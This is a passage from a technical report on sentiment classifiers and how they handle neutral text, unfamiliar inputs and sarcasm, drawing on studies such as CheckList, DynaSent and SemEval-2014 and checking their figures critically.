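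Both findings are compatible with Koppel and Schler. Neutral texts can be in the middle on average even if many of them are far from it, and many positive and negative texts can be in the middle too. A band works only if it contains most of the neutral texts and few positive or negative ones.

Developers still treat a band of middle scores as neutral, sometimes with good reason. *Lex2Sent* (2022) explains that VADER, a tool that scores text with a list of sentiment words, labels text positive only if it scores above 0.05 and negative only if it scores below −0.05. Words that aren't on the list add nothing to the score, so a plain factual sentence often scores exactly 0.

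The method is harder to defend for a trained classifier. *Voting Booklet Bias* (2023) uses one with only two labels, "for" and "against", to analyse Swiss political texts. It counts a text as neutral if the probability of "for" is within one standard deviation of 0.5, calculated over the texts on that issue. The neutral band is therefore widest where the classifier's scores are most spread out. If half the texts on an issue scored 0.1 and half scored 0.9, the standard deviation would be 0.4, and every text would count as neutral.

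### Training on neutral posts

Koppel and Schler addressed this by including neutral posts in training and building three classifiers, one for each pair of labels: positive or negative, positive or neutral, and negative or neutral. Each classifier labels a new post, so there are eight possible patterns of results. In six of them, two classifiers choose the same label. In the other two, each classifier chooses a different label. For all eight patterns, Mozetič and colleagues gave the new post the label that was most common among training posts with the same pattern.

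On the television posts, the pairwise combination reached a three-way accuracy of 74.1%, compared with 54.8% for the best band. Neutral examples help with words like "finale". If factual posts mention the finale as often as enthusiastic ones do, the positive-against-neutral classifier gives the word a weight near zero, so "The finale airs at nine" no longer looks like praise.

Neutral posts even improved accuracy at telling positive posts from negative ones, from 67.3% to 75.1%, which removed about a quarter of the errors. This is likely because comparisons with neutral text show which words express an opinion and which merely relate to the subject.

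However, the 67.3% is hard to reconcile with the band test. An accuracy of 52.7% without a band means about 1,040 correct answers, all on the 1,316 positive and negative posts, so the classifier got 79% of those posts right. The two tests must have differed in some way, perhaps in which posts the classifier had already seen in training. The pairwise method's 19-point advantage over the band may therefore not come from a like-for-like comparison.

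The nearest thing to a replication is the tweet study by Mozetič and colleagues, which compared six classifiers in all 13 languages. One used a neutral band on a classifier trained only on positive and negative tweets, and another was a pairwise combination trained on all three kinds. The best classifiers were statistically indistinguishable. The pairwise combination was in the top group on both main measures and the band was not, which fits the earlier result, but the test compared only rankings, so it doesn't show the size of the advantage. The data may also have favoured the band slightly, because tweets that two people gave opposite labels went into the neutral class, which put some truly in-between tweets there.

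Martín-Valdivia and colleagues trained a classifier on camera reviews, leaving out the 96 three-star ones. They then used it to label those 96 as positive or negative, and trained a new classifier on all the reviews. The final classifier still has no neutral label.

### A classifier that never saw a complaint

Koppel and Schler also trained a classifier on only positive and neutral posts, then tested it on negative ones. It labeled none of them positive. Of their results, this is the closest to the case of the shop whose classifier labeled every complaint positive, but their classifier had neutral posts to contrast with the praise.

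It makes sense that the neutral posts helped, because they lower the classifier's constant term and the weights of ordinary words, so a post needs words typical of praise to be classified as positive.

But the lack of any exceptions is surprising, because complaints often contain words of praise. Wiegand and Klakow observed that people who write lukewarm reviews tend to recall what they used to like. A classifier that counts words would probably label "I used to love this show" as praise.

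Labelling errors should also have produced a few exceptions. In Mozetič and colleagues' data, when the same person labelled an English tweet twice, the two labels were opposites 2.7% of the time. At that rate, about 53 of the 1,974 television posts would switch between positive and negative on a second reading, including roughly 27 first labelled negative. A classifier that was any good at recognising praise should have called some of those 27 positive.

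If half of the 1,316 opinionated posts were negative, a classifier that called just 1% of complaints positive would have had about one chance in 750 of making no such error, so luck is not a good explanation. More likely, the classifier rarely called any new post positive, or the negative posts differed from the positive ones in some incidental way, such as being about different shows.

No later study appears to have repeated the test, although the tweet dataset from Mozetič and colleagues is public and would suit it well. For now, it seems reasonable to think that neutral examples make a classifier much less likely to mistake complaints for praise, but they may not prevent every such mistake.

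### Higher scores without neutral text

Twenty years on, developers still drop neutral text, and their scores still go up when they do. Saputra, Alamsyah and colleagues (2026), in *IndoBERT-Sentiment*, trained two versions of an Indonesian classifier that takes a topic and a text as input. The version with three labels, trained on 31,360 examples, was 88.1% accurate. For the other version they removed the neutral examples, which made up 55.2% of the data, and accuracy rose to 96.06%. (GPT-4o-mini, a language model, supplied the labels, so both figures measure agreement with that model.)

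The 96.06% comes from a test without neutral text. In the original mix, 55.2% of the texts were neutral, and the two-label version would get all of those wrong. Its accuracy would be around 0.448 × 96.06% = 43%, lower than the 55.2% a program would get by always answering "neutral". If the three-label version stayed at 88.1% whatever the mix, the two-label version would be more accurate only when less than about 8% of the texts were neutral.

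Saputra and colleagues recommend the two-label version to users who only need a positive-or-negative signal, or who have already filtered their texts, for example by removing those irrelevant to the topic. Removing irrelevant texts doesn't seem to be enough, because 24.2% of the relevant texts in their own data were neutral, which would limit accuracy to about 73%.

The two versions had different training data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the test. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) isolated that effect in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* by scoring the same predictions with and without neutral items. They tested 13 models on 1,274 Turkish shop reviews, 288 of them neutral. In the table, BERTurk is a language model fine-tuned on positive, negative and neutral reviews, while Qwen3 32B and Magibu 11B are general-purpose models that received only a prompt.

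| Model | Accuracy, all reviews | Accuracy, neutral reviews left out | Neutral reviews found (of 288) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk | 83.7% | 90.4% | 175 |
| Qwen3 32B | 77.3% | 90.8% | 90 |
| Magibu 11B | 72.4% | 90.9% | 27 |

Leaving out the neutral reviews reverses the order of these three models. The differences in the middle column are too small to mean much, but on the full test BERTurk scores 11 points higher than Magibu. BERTurk loses its lead partly because it answers "neutral" more often, which still counts as wrong for a positive or negative review. When it answered "positive" or "negative" for one of those reviews, it was right 99.3% of the time.

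### When neutral text is rare

As in the Spotify reviews, neutral text in film reviews from Kazakhstan is too rare to affect accuracy much. Yeshpanov (2026), in *100,000+ Movie Reviews from Kazakhstan*, labelled 100,502 reviews by hand, of which 4.3% were neutral. The best classifier, a fine-tuned multilingual language model, RemBERT, had an F1 of 0.97 for positive reviews, 0.94 for negative and 0.56 for neutral.

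RemBERT's overall accuracy was 95%. Only 439 of the 9,664 test reviews were neutral, so a classifier that never answered "neutral" could have scored as high as 95.5%. RemBERT found 52% of the neutral reviews, or about 228, so removing its neutral label would have lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points. Its weakness on neutral reviews is easier to see in the average of the three F1 scores, which was 0.82.

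Some of the errors are understandable. One reviewer was surprised that an Indian film was nothing like the ones they remembered from childhood, and asked where the dances had gone. Yeshpanov labelled this review neutral, but RemBERT labelled it negative. Another reviewer praised the actors but thought the director and screenwriter should improve, and RemBERT labelled that review positive.

Neutral reviews may be hard to classify because they are rare, because they are ambiguous, or both. *Hybrid TF–IDF Logistic Regression and MLP Neural Baseline* (2026) found that most errors on Indonesian social media posts involved the neutral class, and it attributes these errors to both causes. The results of Saputra and colleagues suggest that rarity matters a lot. Neutral was the most common label in their data and had the highest F1 of the three, at 0.90. "Positive", which made up only 11.8% of the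 examples, had the lowest, at 0.79.

Poor labels can also make a classifier look worse than it is. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) compared a classifier's output on app reviews with star ratings and found a neutral F1 of 0.14. When two people labelled reviews from the text alone, the F1 rose to 0.54. The two people labelled 41 reviews neutral and the classifier labelled 89 neutral, so the F1 implies that it found about 35 of the 41. Its main fault was labelling too many reviews neutral, whereas RemBERT missed almost half of the neutral reviews.

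## Plain factual sentences given to models trained on film reviews

Real reviews make it hard to tell why a classifier failed. A three-star review may be neutral, mixed or mislabelled. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) wrote their own test sentences, many of them so simple that their sentiment is hard to dispute, such as "That is a private aircraft."

They gave these sentences to five sentiment classifiers. Three were paid services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The other two were the language models BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SST-2, the film-review dataset without a neutral class.

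### How CheckList works

In Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList method, a tester lists the capabilities that a task requires, such as handling relevant vocabulary, typos, negation or a change of mind ("I used to hate this airline, although now I like it"). The tester then writes up to three types of test for each capability.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels. For example, "The food is not poor" should be labelled positive or neutral. An invariance test changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as swapping Cuba for Canada in a tweet to an airline. The classifier fails if its label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. A directional test makes a change that should not move the score in a particular direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet, for instance, should not raise the sentiment score by more than 0.1. Google's score rose by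 more than that in 34.6% of cases with additions like this one. Invariance and directional tests can use unlabelled text because they only compare a classifier's predictions before and after the change.

To produce many sentences, the tester writes a template with slots, such as "I {negation} {verb} the {thing}", and a list of words for each slot. The software then generates every combination. Two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service") make 12 sentences, and ten entries per slot would make 1,000. The tester can also use a language model to fill the blank in a sentence like "I really ___ the flight" with words such as "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", then sort them by sentiment. *Multilingual CheckList* (K, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to Hindi and nine other languages, partly by machine-translating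 finished sentences and using an algorithm to recover templates from the translations.

Each neutral test in *CheckList* (2020) probably has 500 sentences, judging by the released code, where the file of sentiment sentences has a name ending in "n500", and by the failure rates on these tests, which are all multiples of 0.2%. The sentences are generated from templates and share a few patterns, so a failure rate is better evidence of how a model handles those patterns than of how it handles neutral text in general.

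### The neutral tests

The table gives the share of sentences that each classifier failed. The last row is for comparison.

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | "That is a private aircraft." | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 81.8% |
| Negated neutral words | "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
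| Words of praise or complaint | "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

BERT was 92.7% accurate on held-out film reviews, and RoBERTa was 94.8% accurate. Their fine-tuning data contained neither neutral text nor text about airlines, so either gap could explain the failures in the first row. The last row suggests that the missing neutral text was the cause, because the two models almost never misclassified sentences about airlines that contained a clear opinion, and they did better on these sentences than all three services.

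Ribeiro and colleagues had no access to the services' training data, but the services do have a neutral label and usually applied it correctly to the simplest sentences. They often failed when the sentence contained "not". Amazon's failure rate rose from 4.8% on sentences like "That is a private aircraft" to 74.2% on sentences like "This aircraft is not private", which express no more of an attitude. Presumably the services treated "not" as a sign of a complaint because it is more common in complaints than in praise.

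The services' figures date from November 2019, and a repeat in April 2020 gave similar results. These figures are weak evidence of how the same companies' current products perform. The BERT and RoBERTa figures still apply to the models tested, because a fine-tuned model gives the same answers unless it is retrained. Developers can still download models of this kind.

Later studies have reused the sentences. In *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) gave them to general-purpose language models, with "neutral" named in the prompt as an option. They report the harmonic mean of each model's accuracy on SST-2 and its average pass rate on all the sentiment tests. This was 72.7 for the smallest model, Flan-T5-Small, and 93.1 for the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's average pass rate must therefore have been at least 87%.

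Luz de Araujo and Roth also added rules to the prompt, such as one saying that neutral words make a neutral sentence. Averaged over all the models, scores on tests of neutral text were among those that rose most. But ChatGPT's overall score fell to 89.4, and it sometimes applied the wrong rule. Without the rules about vocabulary, it called "We found this company." positive, on the grounds that the speaker's sentiment should outweigh other people's.

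*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied tests similar to CheckList's invariance tests to language models. It ran about 550,000 groups of these tests, covering sentiment and three other tasks. The average failure rate was 18%, and GPT-4 had the lowest at 14%. These tests measure whether answers stay consistent, so a model that called every factual sentence positive could still pass them.

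### Is the test fair to a two-label model?

BERT and RoBERTa had no neutral label, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted any probability of "positive" between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. Both models still failed more than 67% of the sentences, the rate expected if their probabilities had been random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Still, the models were not trained to score within the band. Every SST-2 example is either positive or negative, and the loss always falls when the model becomes more certain of the right label. The comparison with Amazon is therefore a poor way to rank the models, but it is a fair guide to what happens if a company uses a two-label model on ordinary messages and hopes that unclear cases will score near 50%.

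Some of the failures could be near misses, because a probability of 0.68 fails just as 0.99 does. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) suggests that most are not. It ran the same sentiment tests on another BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2, with the same band, and found that the model's average confidence was 0.97. An answer inside the band has a confidence of at most 0.67, so even if every other answer had a confidence of exactly 1, no more than 9% of answers could have been inside it. (The average includes sentences with clear opinions, where high confidence is appropriate, so confidence on the neutral ones may have been somewhat lower.)

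The same study shows that a model can pass with only two outputs. When training included CheckList sentences, with neutral ones given a target of 50% positive and 50% negative, BERT's average pass rate rose from about 61% to about 97%. Its accuracy on SST-2 barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.3%. The pass rates, calculated from the study's combined scores, cover all the sentiment tests, but an average of 97% leaves little room for failures on neutral sentences. BERT's earlier failures on neutral sentences came more from a lack of neutral examples than from the lack of a third label.

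### What decides the answer when there is no opinion

Hugging Face hosts a copy of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, that was fine-tuned on SST-2. Its model card (the page that describes the model to users), Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, gives its accuracy as 91.3%. The card also warns about sentences of the form "This film was filmed in" followed by a country. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.89 when the country is France and 0.08 when it is Afghanistan.

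Neither sentence contains an opinion. On the scale of the word-count classifier's sum z, a probability of 0.89 corresponds to 2.1 and 0.08 to −2.4. Changing the country moves z by 4.5, enough to turn a fairly confident positive prediction into a fairly confident negative one.

Such an effect can go unnoticed on ordinary reviews because the country name changes the label only when the text contains nothing stronger. Suppose a reviewer adds a phrase of strong praise that raises the score by 6. This figure is invented, and fine-tuned models don't combine words by simple addition. The totals are then 8.1 for France and 3.6 for Afghanistan, or 99.97% and 97% positive. The model labels both reviews correctly, so a held-out test of clearly opinionated reviews would rarely reveal the difference.

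Ribeiro and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They also tested factual sentences such as "I am a black woman". The three services always labelled these neutral. BERT always labelled them negative if they contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive if they contained "Asian" or "straight". By contrast, when the researchers swapped place names in real tweets to airlines, BERT failed only 7.6% of the time and RoBERTa 6.4%. Many of those tweets contain a complaint or a thank-you, which would outweigh the place name.

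The associations could come from the film reviews or from the general text the language model learned from earlier. Films set in Afghanistan are often about war, and so is much of the news from there. The general text is probably the main source for country names, since few short extracts from film reviews mention Afghanistan. If so, removing a few SST-2 reviews that link a country with negative sentiment wouldn't help much, but adding neutral examples that mention many countries might.

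Individual words can even override the opinion a sentence expresses. For *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) had a language model generate 100,000 sentences, looked for those that it and a smaller classifier labelled differently, and turned the recurring errors into templates. The DistilBERT model labelled "I was blown away by this book" negative, whatever noun replaced "book". A larger RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 15 sentiment datasets got 98.8% of those sentences right, so broader training data can correct some associations. But both models labelled every version of "This book is a perfect little atrocity" positive. The templates don't test neutral text because the study used only positive and negative labels.

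### Neutral labels that aren't neutral

CheckList's neutral sentences get their label from the person who wrote the template. Many datasets instead take neutral labels from the middle of a rating scale, which is much less reliable.

Potts and colleagues built DynaSent partly to address this. It has 121,634 sentences, and five people checked each one. In the first round, Potts and colleagues took sentences from Yelp reviews, choosing half of them because an existing classifier had labeled them positive when they came from one-star reviews or negative when they came from five-star reviews. In the second round, people rewrote sentences to try to fool an improved classifier.

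The checkers could answer "positive", "negative", "no sentiment" or "mixed". "Good food nasty attitude by hostesses." therefore no longer had to share a label with "I scheduled the work for 3 weeks later." (The existing classifier, which had learned "neutral" mostly from three-star reviews, called both negative.)

At least three of the five checkers agreed that 45,076 of the 94,459 first-round training sentences (48%) had no sentiment. Although the sample isn't random, it shows that plain statements are common in reviews. Another 3,900 sentences were mixed, and 10,071 had no majority for any label. Even a bare fact can be a complaint in context. For example, three of the five checkers labeled "However there is a 2 hr seating time limit." negative.

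Potts and colleagues then relabeled the development set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank by the same process. In the table below, the rows show the original labels and the columns show the new ones.

| Original label | Now positive | Now negative | Now neutral | Now mixed | No majority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 367 | 5 | 23 | 34 | 15 | 444 |
| Negative | 2 | 359 | 8 | 35 | 24 | 428 |
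| Neutral | 64 | 57 | 44 | 39 | 25 | 229 |

More than 80% of the positive and negative sentences kept their label, but only 44 of the 229 neutral ones (19%) did. Potts and colleagues explain that raters use the middle of a scale for mixed and uncertain cases as well as for a lack of sentiment. This accounts for some of the change, but 121 of the 229 sentences were relabeled as simply positive or negative. Mild opinions seem to be at least as large a problem as mixed ones.

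The table also shows that SST-2 contains some neutral text, although it is described as having none. The 872 sentences in the first two rows are SST-2's development set, and the checkers found no sentiment in 31 of them (3.6%). If the training data are similar, a model fine-tuned on SST-2 sees a little neutral text, but always with the label "positive" or "negative". This would teach it to give confident answers about factual sentences.

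Neutral sentences look much easier to classify when the labels are better. A classifier trained on older datasets plus the first round of DynaSent had a neutral F1 (out of 100) of 83.5 on DynaSent's first-round test and 45.2 on the treebank's. Potts and colleagues estimate human performance on the first-round test at 86.9. The comparison between the two tests somewhat favors DynaSent, because its test includes only sentences on which at least four checkers agreed.

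The two meanings of "neutral" also conflict in training. When Potts and colleagues took a classifier trained on the older datasets and fine-tuned it on growing samples of DynaSent, its neutral F1 rose on DynaSent but fell sharply on the treebank, Yelp and Amazon. They attribute this largely to label shift, but in this report's terms it is closer to concept shift, because similar sentences have different labels in the two kinds of data. A developer who combines neutral examples from several datasets may therefore end up with a classifier that applies the label inconsistently.

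### Low confidence as a warning sign

If a classifier were less confident on unfamiliar text, it could abstain by returning no label, and perhaps pass the text to a person. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested the simplest version of this idea in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They used the probability of the classifier's chosen label, called the maximum softmax probability, and treated low values as a warning. Correct answers on familiar inputs tended to have higher values than errors or answers on unfamiliar inputs. They also observed that classifiers rarely divide the probability evenly among the labels when an input is unfamiliar. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the method as hard to beat.

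A two-label classifier that abstains whenever its maximum probability is below 2/3 is applying CheckList's neutral band, which is much like the band that Koppel and Schler tested in 2006. CheckList's results imply that, under this rule, BERT would have abstained on 5.4% of the simplest factual sentences and RoBERTa on 18.2%.

A stricter threshold would catch more of these sentences but would also discard correct labels on real reviews. DistilBERT gives the sentence about Afghanistan a 92% probability of being negative, so the threshold would have to be above 0.92 to catch it. The classifier would then also leave unlabelled every real review whose predicted label had a probability of 90%, and if its probabilities are accurate, about nine in ten of those labels would have been correct.

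Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no threshold can fix this. A classifier's confidence measures how clearly an input belongs to one known label rather than another, but it doesn't measure whether the input belongs to any of them. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may be confident about a picture of an airplane if the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs. Similarly, a country name can make a sentiment classifier confident about a sentence with no sentiment.

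Li and colleagues found the opposite error in image classifiers, which had low confidence in familiar pictures that showed several things at once. Confidence separated these pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Mixed reviews are the equivalent in sentiment analysis. A classifier that abstains when unsure may withhold an answer on "Great screen, terrible battery" and still label "The parcel came on Tuesday" with confidence.

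Their one language experiment used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They set the threshold so that BART accepted 95% of familiar examples, then tested it on two other datasets. It accepted over 95% of the examples from the first, SNLI, and over 92% from the second, so it did little or no better than accepting 95% of all examples at random. SNLI is a harsh test because it poses the same task with the same labels, and a user might well want BART to answer SNLI examples instead of flagging them.

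Newer methods are better at detecting some kinds of unfamiliar text. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) tested a classifier trained on news articles with text from four other datasets. The paper's score beat the maximum softmax probability on all four, and methods that compare a new text with the training texts did best. *AP-OOD* (2026) used information about each token (a word or part of a word) in the input to improve detection for models that summarise and translate.

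These methods might well flag a sentence about a private aircraft as unlike a film review. "The film is two hours long" would be harder to flag, because it differs from the training data only in lacking an opinion, and the one-class detectors discussed earlier often missed differences in sentiment between texts on the same subject.

*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to that case. It tested models on descriptions of plausible medical complaints, such as migraine, that matched none of their six labels. It used entropy to measure how widely the models spread their probability across the labels, where 0 bits means complete certainty and 2.58 bits means an even split over all six. The models' ordinary outputs had between 1.0 and 2.1 bits. One of the proposed methods reached about 2.5, almost an even split. This is the right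 response when no label fits, but it only helps if the same method remains confident about text that fits one.

The more direct remedy is to add a class for everything else and train on examples of it. Li and colleagues found that this works only if the examples resemble the inputs the classifier later receives. They trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like the two original classes.

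The retrained BERT also did worse on kinds of sentence it had not trained on. Its average pass rate was about 97% when it had trained on every kind of CheckList sentence, about 91% when its training left out the kind being tested, and about 71% when its training left out the whole group of related tests. A company that trains its classifier on neutral delivery messages should therefore expect good results on other delivery messages, but would need to check separately whether the classifier can recognise a neutral question about a refund.

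## Sarcastic tweets given to classifiers trained on ordinary tweets

In *SemEval-2014 Task 9*, Rosenthal, Nakov and colleagues (2014) give the tweet "Thanks manager for putting me on the schedule for Sunday" as an example of sarcasm. The tweet is a complaint, but none of its words express one. Their annotators marked "Thanks" as positive and the whole message as negative.

A word-count classifier would probably get it wrong. Suppose "thanks" has a weight of +1.8, "Sunday" has +0.2, "manager" and "schedule" have −0.2 each, and everything else, including the constant term, is 0 (invented figures). Then

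z = 1.8 + 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.6

and the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 83%.

Adjusting the weights to correct this error would cause errors on other tweets. "Thanks" by itself should score above zero, and "on the schedule for Sunday" should score about zero because it only states a fact. The classifier adds the two scores, so the whole tweet also scores above zero. The tweet is a complaint because of how the two phrases combine, and a classifier that counts single words has no weight for combinations.

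A fine-tuned language model can represent the combination, but it needs examples to learn from, and ordinary tweets contain few. *Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation* (Riloff, Qadir and colleagues, 2013) reports that people judged only 29 of 1,600 random tweets without a sarcasm hashtag (1.8%) to be sarcastic. The shop's positive-only classifier labels sarcasm positive because it labels everything positive. A classifier trained on ordinary tweets has plenty of complaints in its training data, but hardly any worded as praise.

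### The SemEval-2014 test

SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams run their programs on shared data. In the 2014 Twitter task, 44 teams labelled whole messages as positive, negative or neutral. The training set included all three labels, with 3,662 positive tweets, 1,466 negative and 4,600 neutral. If sarcasm was as rare there as in Riloff and colleagues' random sample, about 175 of the 9,728 tweets were sarcastic.

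For the test, the organisers collected 86 tweets with the hashtag #sarcasm and hid the hashtag from the annotators who labelled them. They shuffled these tweets in with almost 9,000 other messages, including ordinary tweets, text messages and sentences from the blogging site LiveJournal. SemEval's *Task Description* had told the teams to expect a test set from a "surprise domain", but didn't mention sarcasm.

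The score is the average of the F1 for "positive" and the F1 for "negative", out of 100.

| Team | Ordinary tweets | Sarcastic tweets | Blog sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeamX | 70.96 | 56.50 | 69.44 |
| coooolll | 70.14 | 46.66 | 72.90 |
| NRC-Canada | 69.85 | 58.16 | 74.84 |
| SentiKLUE | 67.02 | 43.36 | 73.99 |

TeamX had the highest score on ordinary tweets, but its score dropped by more than 14 points on sarcastic ones. NRC-Canada scored highest of any team on sarcastic tweets, almost 12 points below its own score on ordinary tweets. The other two teams in the table each dropped by more than 23 points.

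### Was sarcasm the cause?

With only 86 tweets in the test, an accuracy of 55% has a margin of error of 10 to 11 points either way, and the average of two F1 scores is probably at least as noisy. Bad luck could therefore explain part of NRC-Canada's 23-point loss, though it is unlikely to explain all of it. Rosenthal and colleagues report a sharp drop for most teams, but all the teams were tested on the same 86 tweets, so an unlucky selection would have hurt many of them at once.

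The mix of labels also differed. Negative tweets made up 47% of the sarcastic set, 11% of the ordinary test set and 15% of the training data. This difference, called label shift, could lower a score even if sarcasm had no effect.

The label mix in the sarcastic set would probably have raised the scores. Suppose a classifier finds 70% of positive tweets and 60% of negative ones. It labels 15% of negative tweets positive and 5% of positive tweets negative, and it labels 20% of neutral tweets positive and 8% negative. If those rates stay fixed and only the label mix changes, it scores 66.0 with the mix in the ordinary test, 68.8 with that in the blog sentences and 71.7 with that in the sarcastic set. The same rate of false alarms lowers the precision of "negative" much less when negative tweets are common than when they are rare. The effect can reverse for a classifier that misses most negative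 tweets, but such a classifier would be unlikely to score near 70 on ordinary tweets.

The blog sentences fit this calculation. They were 27% negative and came from a different kind of website, yet three of the four teams in the table did better on them than on ordinary tweets, and the fourth, TeamX, scored only 1.5 points lower. Neither the larger share of negative sentences nor the unfamiliar source seems to have lowered scores much.

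Sarcasm generally hurt the programs less in the competition's second task, in which they labelled marked phrases instead of whole messages. "Thanks" in the tweet about Sunday counts as positive there, because the label describes what the phrase expresses, not what the writer meant. SentiKLUE lost 5.5 points on phrases from sarcastic tweets, compared with 23.7 on whole messages. A team called senti.ue gained 2.2 points on phrases and lost 8.5 on messages. The difference was smaller for NRC-Canada, which lost 9.5 points on phrases and 11.7 on messages.

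Subject matter is harder to rule out. The organisers found their ordinary tweets by searching for topics such as the Kindle and the Japanese earthquake, while people who use #sarcasm may write more about work, school and the weather. A better test would compare each sarcastic tweet with a sincere complaint about the same thing.

#### Flipping the label

Annotators labelled 40 of the 86 sarcastic tweets in Rosenthal and colleagues' data negative, 33 positive and 13 neutral. A program that classified every tweet as positive and then flipped it to negative would be wrong on 46 of them. Rosenthal and colleagues write that sarcasm indicates that a message's polarity "should be flipped", but their own data don't support this as a rule.

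Some of the 33 positive labels may be mistakes, since the annotators couldn't see the hashtag and might have taken a sarcastic tweet at face value. If so, a classifier that made the same mistake was scored as correct, and the true losses were larger than the table shows. Others may be correct, because people also use sarcasm to praise, as in "Worst sister ever, she only baked me three cakes" (an invented example).

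### Praise for a bad situation

The tweet about Sunday expresses gratitude for something unpleasant. Riloff and colleagues built a program that finds this pattern. It starts from a single word, "love", and 175,000 tweets, of which 35,000 have a sarcasm hashtag, and works as follows:

1. It collects short verb phrases that come right after "love" in the tagged tweets, such as "being ignored".
2. For each phrase, it takes all the tweets in which the phrase follows "love" and computes the share that have the hashtag. If "love being ignored" occurs in ten tweets and nine are tagged, the share is 0.9. The program keeps up to 20 phrases with a share of at least 0.8 and treats them as negative situations.
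3. It looks for expressions near those situations, such as "enjoy" or "so much fun", and keeps a few that pass a similar test as positive phrases. Then it returns to the first step with the longer list.

The program ended up with 239 negative situations, among them "waking up early" and "getting yelled", and 46 positive phrases.

Riloff and colleagues tested the lists on 3,000 tweets, 693 of them sarcastic. When a positive verb phrase came shortly before a negative situation, the tweet was sarcastic 70% of the time, but this pattern found only 9% of the sarcastic tweets. A classifier trained on single words and word pairs found 39%, with a precision of 64%, and the best combination of the two methods found 44%. Most of the pattern's false alarms came from situations that were too general. For example, the program had learned "working" as a negative situation, so it flagged "I love working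 there".

The same test shows why sarcasm is so misleading for a sentiment classifier. Of the sarcastic tweets, 77% contained a positive word from one standard sentiment list, and only 26% contained a negative one. People who sarcastically praise being ignored rarely add that it is unpleasant, because everyone knows. Readers infer the complaint from the situation, but a score based on words mostly picks up the praise. These positive words raise the score in the same way as words added to fool a classifier, though sarcastic writers don't intend that.

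Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, express the contrast as a formula. A text u is sarcastic if

sgn(M(u)) ≠ sgn(E(C(u)))

Here M(u) is the literal polarity of the text on a scale from −1 to 1, C(u) is the situation behind it, and E is how people would normally feel about that situation. The function sgn returns +1, 0 or −1 and treats anything within 0.05 of zero as 0. For the tweet about Sunday, M might be 0.8 and E might be −0.6, so the signs differ.

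Read literally, the formula also fits some plain reports that aren't sarcastic. "They put me on the schedule for Sunday" has a literal polarity of about 0 but describes the same unwelcome situation, so the signs differ again. Inoshita and Mizuno's program therefore also has a language model estimate whether the writer intends sarcasm, and combines the results with logistic regression.

### Which kind of shift is it?

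Write w for a tweet's word counts, c for the context, meaning everything relevant that the counts leave out, and y for the right label. Then

p(y|w) = Σ p(y|w, c) p(c|w)

where the sum runs over all contexts. Suppose there are only two contexts for the words of the Sunday tweet. Either the writer wanted the shift, and the tweet is positive, or the writer didn't, and it is negative. Among ordinary tweets with these words, say 80% of the writers wanted the shift. Among tweets with #sarcasm, say 5% did.

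For a classifier that receives only the word counts, the chance that "positive" is correct falls from 80% to 5%. This is concept shift, because the same features now usually have a different correct label. But a colleague who knows whether the writer wanted to work the shift would give the same label as before in each context. For the colleague, p(y|w, c) is unchanged and only the mix of inputs is different, which is covariate shift. So the kind of shift depends on which inputs the model receives.

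Sarcasm that is clear from the text alone calls for a different remedy than sarcasm that depends on outside context. "I love being ignored" contains everything a reader needs. Its correct label is almost always "negative", whoever writes it, so a model that receives the words in order faces covariate shift, and more examples of sarcasm should help. If the necessary context is outside the text, more examples can teach a model only how often such words are sarcastic, and it would need more input to label each case correctly.

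*A GAN and LLM-Driven Data Augmentation Framework for Dynamic Linguistic Pattern Modeling* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Chinese social network Weibo. In a discussion about how little sunshine the city of Chengdu gets, a user quotes its official slogan, "the happiest city". The comment could be loyal or mocking, but the user's earlier comments are often sarcastic, which suggests mockery.

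Wang and colleagues therefore give their classifier a summary of each user's history, including how often the user has been sarcastic before, and it reaches an F1 of about 0.91 for both sarcastic and non-sarcastic comments. That figure probably overstates how well the approach would work on real users. They used one program to generate the comments and another to generate the user histories, so the classifier may partly have learned patterns specific to those programs.

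### Who decides what is sarcastic?

Anyone who wants to add sarcasm to a training set needs labelled examples, and the three usual sources of labels have different biases.

#### Hashtags

The easiest way to collect sarcastic posts is to find ones their writers have tagged, with #sarcasm on Twitter or "/s" on Reddit. The label comes from the writer, who knows whether the post is sarcastic, but the method misses sarcasm that the writer didn't think needed a tag. It also treats every untagged post as sincere. In *iSarcasm* (2019), Oprea and Magdy add that a tag can be the subject of a post, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!"

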